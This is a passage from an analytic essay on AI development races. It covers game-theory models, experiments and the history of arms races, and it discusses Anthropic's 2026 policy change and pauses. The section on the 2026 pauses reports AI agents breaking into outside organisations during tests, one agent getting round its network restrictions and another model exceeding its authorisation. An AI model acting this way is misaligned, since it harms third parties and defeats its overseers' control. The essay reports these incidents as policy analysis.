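An executive who expects superintelligence to end disease might put V at 10 and see no trap until the risk reaches 81%. Someone with a pleasant life and no wish to dominate anybody might put V at 1.2 and would then be in an assurance game at a risk of 17%. The two could therefore disagree about whether to race even if they agreed about the risk.

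In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used a similar set of games to argue that the AI race may not be an arms race. In her arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, but if it builds alone it takes everything the other side has, worth 10, so it is always better to build. In her suicide race, any building destroys everything, so a builder loses 11, a bystander loses 10, and nobody has a reason to build. In her third game, any building brings a 50% chance of disaster. If the other side doesn't build, building is worth −1 and not building is worth 0. If the other side does build, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10, so each side wants to do whatever the other does.

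With Grace's payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a risk of 45%. Above 90%, a player should not build even if the other does, because building lowers a player's payoff by 1 for certain and the chance of surviving to benefit is too small. So whether d cancels depends on that certain loss being small as well as on the danger being shared.

Grace argues that people near the suicide race might need little more than good information. Hardly anyone eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it is bad for them. That seems right for a danger that everyone recognises, but the knowledge has to be widespread, because a single developer who thinks that building superintelligence is good for them would be enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

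The commentator Hunter Ash has argued that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Nuclear deterrence works, he says, because a country can build bombs without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate. A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, as in the table with V = 2, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad.

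This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, in the post's model or in the table here. The loser's payoff matters only when the rival races, and in that case racing is already the better choice. Fear of being dominated therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean a developer must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At d = 0.6, if losing counts as −2, which is worse than death, the developer has to be 80% sure instead of 60%.

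According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, they are in an assurance game only if they think disaster is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Most people would probably say that about human extinction. But one commenter objected that for someone in charge of an AI project, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person might accept a risk that most people would not.

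### When the rival is already racing

Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion than Grace. In his model, two players each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V, and deploying costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes ruin, a loss of D for each player. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize, so the player who deploys expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the player who waits expects −(1 − π)D. Both face the same expected loss from ruin, so deploying first is better than waiting whenever πV is more than I.

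Suppose deploying costs 1, the chance of safety is one half and ruin means a loss of 20. A player who is afraid of coming second deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 2. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 22, when the expected gain covers the expected loss. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If ruin means a loss of 200, the region stretches from 2 to 202. In this model, a bigger catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss, without deterring any of them.

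The algebra is correct, and it matches the column of the payoff table in which the rival races. But it compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither player deploys. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a player who waits survives. His formula for the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike is the same as his formula for an AGI developer with no rival, and both give 22 with these numbers. The AGI race looks so much worse than the standoff because he assumes that an AGI rival will deploy and a nuclear rival will not.

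Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. But he goes too far when he concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. If the prize is worth 10, deploying first is worth −6 and following is worth −10, while a world in which neither deployed would be worth 0 to both. A player confident that the other would wait should therefore wait too. This makes it an assurance game, in which an agreement could help by making each player confident that the other will wait, even if the payoffs stay the same.

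He prefers remedies that change the payoffs. A developer could post collateral before deployment and lose it if the system had no independent safety certificate. But he estimates that the collateral would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which he admits nobody could pay. Sharing the prize looks more practical. If the loser gets as much as the winner, nobody has a reason to hurry, though the winner would have to keep a promise it made before becoming all-powerful.

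Holding back can also help against an opponent who races, if the time goes into safety research that the opponent can use. In a spreadsheet model by Grace, a player's best choice is to put everything into safety even when unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and choosing safety leaves the player no chance of winning. This is because half of the player's safety work carries over to the opponent and gets it halfway to full safety.

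This works partly because the two sides in Grace's example want fairly similar futures, so losing is not very bad. If the loser in the payoff table gets 1.9 instead of 0.5, and holding back halves the racer's risk from 7% to 3.5%, holding back is worth 1.83 and racing 1.81. With the original 0.5, holding back would be worth 0.48 and racing 1.16. Grace's example therefore offers little reassurance to a developer that expects its enemies to rule it if it loses.

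### When somebody builds it either way

In the payoff table, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organization RAND, assumes instead that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, whatever they choose. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophe, misuse or war.

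Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of winning. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also lowers its payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if the gain is smaller.

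For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. If both countries go at the baseline pace, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c, which is less than 6 once c is above 2, so the dilemma disappears. If its rival accelerates, a country expects 4 − c at the baseline pace and 6 − c if it accelerates too. Both payoffs include the shared cost, so it cancels, as in Tan's model, and accelerating is better by 2 whatever c is.

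Despite its title, the study finds that the race could be either game. In both, two accelerating countries are always worse off than two careful ones, because they have the same chances but also incur c. The study is therefore a better guide to whether countries could agree to be careful than to whether they could agree to stop. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, which is how chicken arises.

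Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If a superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states suffer a loss of C. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. They base the 15% figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

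For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Conditions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

When C is below both thresholds, the states race. When C is between them, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". When C is above both, each state pauses whatever the other does. Uncertainty about the technology helps because a state that races can't be sure its extra speed will bring victory.

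The last column seems to contradict both Tan and the payoff table, where no disaster is large enough to make yielding to a racer worthwhile. The results differ because a pausing state in this model can still win. With little uncertainty, it beats an equally capable racer about 18% of the time and then builds superintelligence safely. Pausing therefore makes a catastrophe less likely, so C no longer cancels. If the pausing state could not win, C would cancel and racing would again be the better reply to a racer.

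This moratorium is strange because even when both states pause, one of them ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares would say nobody knows how to build. The argument for pausing while a rival races is therefore weak if a pause means actually stopping. The more modest result, that a state may prefer to pause when its rival does, doesn't require a pausing state to reach superintelligence before a racing one, and it agrees with Grace and with Abraham and colleagues.

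When states are unequal, one can also pause while the other races, an outcome that the symmetrical table doesn't show. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time at equal speed, the winner takes all, there is little uncertainty and C is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

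Roussel and colleagues think that states are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and they point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are weak evidence of how leaders would choose. President Trump revoked one of their main examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

### More players, more moves

In a game played once, countries can't reward or punish each other for earlier choices. Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, where p is the probability that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. Both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate. Take the earlier example with c = 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma if played once. Suppose that in every round before AGI arrives, each country earns 1 if both keep to the baseline pace and 0.5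 if both accelerate. If p is 90%, a country gains by breaking the agreement only if it earns more than about 6.4 in the first round of doing so. If p is 10%, it gains even if it earns nothing in the meantime, because the prize is so close.

Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed throughout each race. In reality, p would presumably fall as AGI came nearer, so an agreement that held for years could collapse near the end. Punishment also works only if a country can see its rival accelerating. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes existential risks that accumulate, which could create conditions for cooperation.

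Developers can also influence one another's choices, which is impossible when both choose simultaneously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so believing there is a race can start one. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic.

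Small changes to the payoffs in their table can change the case for racing. They begin with the view of people who favour racing, in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. They then argue that a victory might not bring complete domination, and lower the 4 to 3. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, but racing is still better against a country that races and no worse against one that holds back. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 before a cautious country had a positive reason to hold back.

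The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that the others will hold back. Suppose, as a rough guide, that a developer still has to be 60% sure that nobody else will race. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, and rivals decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 66% with four rivals and 59% with five. It can therefore hold back with four rivals but not with five. There are about a dozen serious developers, but if governments can make their own companies stop, the relevant number of players may be closer to two.

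Treating a country as one player is a simplification too. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to win elections, and elections may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. The payoffs also cover only the players. When d is 0.1 and racing suits both developers, everyone else still faces a one-in-ten chance of disaster that they didn't choose.

Countries can do other things besides racing and holding back. A country that feared losing might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A country might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it. In the same collection,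 Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. If he is right, the loser's payoff may be higher than people who favour racing assume, but leaders who believe otherwise might still attack.

Roussel and colleagues note that a country that came second could still build its own superintelligence, which might be uncontrolled even if the winner's was safe. The payoff table includes only the danger from whoever finishes first, so it may make winning carefully look safer than it is.

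Developers also have more options than racing or stopping. They can slow down together by a few months, or keep racing while deciding how much to spend on safety. In models where safety is a matter of degree, competition can reduce it even when every developer would like to be careful.

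## Why do careful developers cut safety when they compete?

Safety work usually takes time. A company might test an AI system for three more months, or move some engineers from the next release to security. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off between safety and speed, which several groups have since extended. Every team in the model wants the AI to be safe, but together they may still run a large risk of disaster.

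### Each team picks a level of safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

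A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI researchers know what money and talent they have without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es, so the cut gains the team 0.01 × es/μ. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now 0.01 less likely to be safe. The team stops cutting when the gain equals this cost, which happens at

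s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if μ is en or more.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at total safety. If one cuts safety by 0.01, its better chance of winning adds 0.01 to its expected payoff and the greater risk of disaster subtracts 0.005, so it makes the cut. Its rival does the same, and both keep cutting until s = 1/2, where the two effects are both 0.005 and cancel out. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and neither team is more likely to win than before, because both have cut by the same amount. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at total safety.

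The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 2, capabilities are so spread out that cutting corners seldom changes who wins, and the same two teams choose total safety. When μ is close to 0, they take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, except perhaps steer research towards methods in which carelessness saves little time.

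### Knowing how close the rival is

Teams behave differently when they know who is ahead. These are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give when μ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
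| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk here. Surprisingly, knowledge of other teams' capabilities raises it too. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader can choose total safety only when its lead is at least e, the level of enmity. Otherwise its safety level is its lead divided by e.

If e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would do better by overtaking. With a lead of only 0.1, the highest safety level the leader could choose without making overtaking worthwhile would be 0.2. Teams that don't know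 how close the race is can't cut their safety in response to a small lead.

There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race in which everyone knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the risk is 42% rather than 73%. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

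AI companies publish test scores with almost every release, so the real race is probably closer to the right-hand column of the table. The teams in the model learn about each other's capability, not their safety work, so the result isn't an argument for keeping safety work secret. An inspector could check a company's precautions without revealing its progress to rivals. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, and Rendall and colleagues worry that racing will make developers more secretive, which would make it harder to debate the risks in public.

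Rendall and colleagues also think that officials who fear falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Every nonzero risk in the table is in double digits, even though no team in the model misjudges the danger.

The model assumes that any team can reach total safety if it goes slowly enough, which is too optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that today's developers cannot reach it at any speed. The model may also be too pessimistic, because it treats safety work purely as a delay. Customers want reliable products, so some of the work that makes an AI system safer also makes it sell better. The race erodes the safety work that mostly benefits people outside the company.

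### Giving the profits away

If enmity causes much of the danger, making it less painful to lose should help. One way to do this is a windfall clause, a developer's promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the model to test whether it would also make the race safer.

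If two firms know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a clause and expects a payoff of 0.4. If both have pledged that the winner will donate half its profits, and both value a donated pound at 80% of a pound they keep, winning safely is worth 0.9 instead of 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5, because the loser also likes the causes that get the money. The second firm then has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises to about 0.65 despite the pledge.

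Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose μ = 2, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), and firms must decide whether to sign before anyone knows who is ahead. If the clause makes the winner donate everything, nobody has a selfish reason to hurry, and all choose total safety. Two firms gain from this if they think donating the prize is less than about 42% as bad as a disaster. For five firms, the limit is about 67%, so some would sign even though they would rather see a rival keep the money than donate it.

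The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm would give up profits alone. A leader so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions without losing its lead has nothing to gain from signing. The winner might also break its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it could even disrupt legal proceedings. Their model also treats the prize as divisible, like money, but a donation would do little to reassure a government that fears living under a rival's superintelligence.

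### Short races and long ones

Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model make one choice and then learn who has won. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race of many steps, with some income at each step and a large prize at the end. At every step a developer chooses safe or unsafe development. In their main example, safe development costs 1 and unsafe development costs nothing but is one and a half times as fast. Two developers divide an income of 4 in proportion to their speed. If nobody catches the unsafe ones, a developer earns this much per step:

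| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The developer that finishes first also takes the prize, or splits it if there is a tie. A developer that has been unsafe throughout then loses everything with probability p. If it has been unsafe half the time, the probability is half of p. Han and colleagues simulated a hundred developers who play this game and copy whichever strategies earn more. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

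In a short race, hardly anything matters except the prize. A prize worth 10,000 that takes 100 steps to reach comes to 100 per step, compared with an income of at most 4. Two unsafe developers reach it in two thirds of the time, so they do better than two safe ones unless p is above 33%. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the prize, so unsafe development keeps spreading until p reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, nearly all developers end up unsafe, though all would be better off safe, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they are careful without it. Below 33%, Han and colleagues say, regulation does harm by holding back progress that is worth the risk.

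In a race of a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so developers care mostly about their income. Everyone would still be better off developing unsafely when p is low. But rivals soon copy a developer that cuts corners, so it gains little and safe strategies spread. Han and colleagues conclude that at some levels of risk, developers are more careful than is good for them, and that regulators should encourage them to take more chances.

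This advice shouldn't be applied to superintelligence. In the main version of the model, the setback hits only the developer who took the risk. Han and colleagues report similar results for short races when the racers share the damage, but they still judge each outcome by the racers' average earnings. A one-in-three chance that a company loses its winnings may be a reasonable gamble. If the neighbors could die, as in the alchemist's town, the acceptable risk would be far lower and much more regulation would be justified.

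The point about timing still applies to developers in late 2026. They earn a lot at each step, as in the long race, but many expect the final prize within a few years, and the closer it seems, the less their ordinary business will restrain them. Regulation also helps across a wider range of conditions when there are more than two developers, because a single unsafe one can take the prize from all the careful ones.

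Who competes with whom may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the game on networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe development became much rarer for almost every combination of speed and risk. Placing developers on a grid where everyone had four neighbours changed almost nothing. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few well-connected firms. But nearly all the frontier developers compete with one another, so they look more like the original model, in which any developer can meet any other.

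### People play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a version of this game for money, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company and competed with one other person, using the step payoffs in the table above. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Playing Safe moved a player forward 1 step and playing Unsafe 1.5 steps, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had always played Unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally smaller for winners who had played Unsafe less often.

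In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect fewer than 7 in the 90% group. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against someone who never does, wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it. If both players see this, they will not both keep choosing Safe.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would affect their play, but it didn't.

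The opponent's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. In the simpler analyses, people had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had been safe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed.

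A setback hurt only the winning player. People might be more careful if their choices could cost bystanders money, or less careful if the prize were a trillion dollars. The study is better evidence that people match each other's risks than it is of how much risk an executive would take.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, their rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The rate for people was 56%. It isn't clear that the models understood the race. The paper checked this closely in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could recall the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Han is an author of both experiments and the original model of the race, so none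 of this work is very independent.

Role-play gives a richer but less exact picture. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies through several years of AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. These findings are the organisers' impressions, without a comparison group, and the games' designers chose which actions would be dangerous. The findings are useful for noticing problems that a formula leaves out, such as theft of a rival's model, but not for estimating how likely any outcome is.

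### Anthropic takes back its promise to pause

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the clearest real case of a developer loosening a safety promise because of its competitors. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that these safeguards had to be in place before the company reached the next level. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

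Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

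The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if an AI system could compress two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logs of its internal development and published reports on risk, but it does not guarantee that it will meet that standard. It also makes commitments that apply if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. The version of the policy that Anthropic issued on 8 July 2026 still has an appendix for these.

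Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have thought the company could not back out of its commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

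Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their model allows a rough check of Anthropic's argument. The two teams that each chose a safety level of 1/2 faced a 50% risk of disaster. If one moves to total safety and the other stays at 1/2, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls to 44%. If the careful team stopped at about 0.83 instead, it would win more often, and the risk would fall slightly further, to 43%. So Anthropic is right that a careful developer can be too slow for everyone's good, but the world is still safer than if the careful team had matched its rival.

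The rival would probably raise its own safety level too, because it has less need to cut corners once it knows that the other team has committed to total safety. Its best choice rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster drops to 12%. Even the careful team's expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. But this works only if the rival believes the promise, and it has reason for doubt, because a team that has promised total safety would still do better by quietly breaking its promise. A firm commitment is valuable because it makes the promise believable, and Anthropic gave up some of that value when it made its policy more flexible.

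The real loss is surely smaller than these numbers. With a dozen developers in the race, one company's caution takes only a little pressure off the others, and they had little reason to rely on a promise that Anthropic could revise. Still, Anthropic treated its rivals' behaviour as fixed when it explained the change. The experiment with human players gives some reason to doubt that it is fixed, since the players responded strongly to what the other side had just done.

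### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the policy change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused work without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, also stayed on hold until 28 August.

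The broader pause in September followed another escape. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

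In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. By autumn it had also postponed its next main training run to January. These steps were more cautious than its new policy required.

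Both companies seem to have stayed at the front despite these pauses. OpenAI says it suffered a real competitive disadvantage in September. It is in a better position to know than outsiders, but it also has a reason to stress the sacrifice. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by Thanksgiving. Anthropic produced its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while its next training run was on hold. Chinese competitors are about six months behind, so a delay of a few weeks wouldn't let them catch up, but the two American companies are much closer to each other. Outsiders can't tell how much further the two companies would have got without pausing.

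The pauses count against the simplest version of the theory, in which a developer in a close race always cuts corners. But they all came after incidents that the companies could see and that could hurt them directly. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so it has selfish reasons to fix the problem even if its rivals don't. In Han and colleagues' terms, that is a private setback. A developer has a much weaker selfish reason to spend months on a danger that has not yet caused an incident and that would hurt everyone else as badly as the developer if it did.

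## Is the rival really racing, and would beating it help?

The American companies that paused in 2026 accepted losing a few weeks to one another. Many of them are more worried about losing time to China, and Amodei gave that as his reason at Davos for not slowing down. His argument holds only if China is trying to reach superintelligence first, or is likely to start trying, and if the world would be better off with the United States getting there before it.

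It is hard to check whether China is racing, partly because believing that it is can make it true. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A country that builds a missile shield may only want to survive an attack, but its neighbour will notice that the country could now attack without fearing retaliation. The neighbour builds more missiles, which the first country takes as proof that it needed the shield. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the problem is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Where neither holds, states that want only safety can drive each other into an arms race and even a war. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis called this the "spiral model".

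AI does badly on both counts. If the first superintelligence could disarm everyone else, attack would be much easier than defence. And the same data centre can run a tutor for schoolchildren or train a system that breaks into military computers, so an official in Beijing who studies satellite photographs of Texas can't tell what the Americans intend. American statements may not reassure him either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". Amodei meant this as a defence of democracy, but the official may think of 1991 as the year the Soviet Union fell apart.

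Suppose the race is an assurance game in which each government should hold back if it is at least 60% sure that the other will. Each starts out 70% sure. The American president then announces a crash programme, purely as a precaution. China's confidence drops to 50%, so it starts a programme too, and the Americans conclude that they were right to start theirs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

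### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. German chemists had split the uranium atom only eight months earlier, and the German army soon set up a uranium project. The fear was reasonable, and it helped launch the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

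By the summer of 1942 the German army had decided that it could not get a bomb in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to small experiments with reactors. The Allies did not learn this for more than two years. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission that followed the troops across Europe looking for German nuclear research, searched the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not about to get one. The following April the mission found the Germans' last reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

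Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but almost none of his colleagues did. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the aim of beating Hitler to the bomb had by then become an outright propaganda lie. That seems too strong, since the project now had another purpose in the war against Japan, but he is right that the original reason was gone.

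American secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union, which the Americans were not racing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union built its own bomb with help from its spies and tested it in August 1949.

This history should worry anyone who expects a race to end when the reason for it does. It is much weaker evidence that the Americans were wrong to start. Nobody in 1939 could have known that the German army would give up, and there was no chance of an agreement with Hitler. Governments also underestimate their rivals. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get its bomb in 1953.

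China's AI developers are also much less mysterious than the German physicists were, because anyone can try their models and see how good they are. Testing the models doesn't reveal the government's intentions, though, so outsiders have to guess at those.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit that October. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

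The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had used spy satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own force, partly in response, and by 1972 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

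The agencies had estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and politicians read this as what it was going to build. People make the same mistake about Chinese AI when they infer from the number of engineers or power stations in China that it plans to reach superintelligence. The American air force also stood to gain from high estimates. Rendall and colleagues see a parallel in the AI companies, which know more than the public and benefit when officials fear China.

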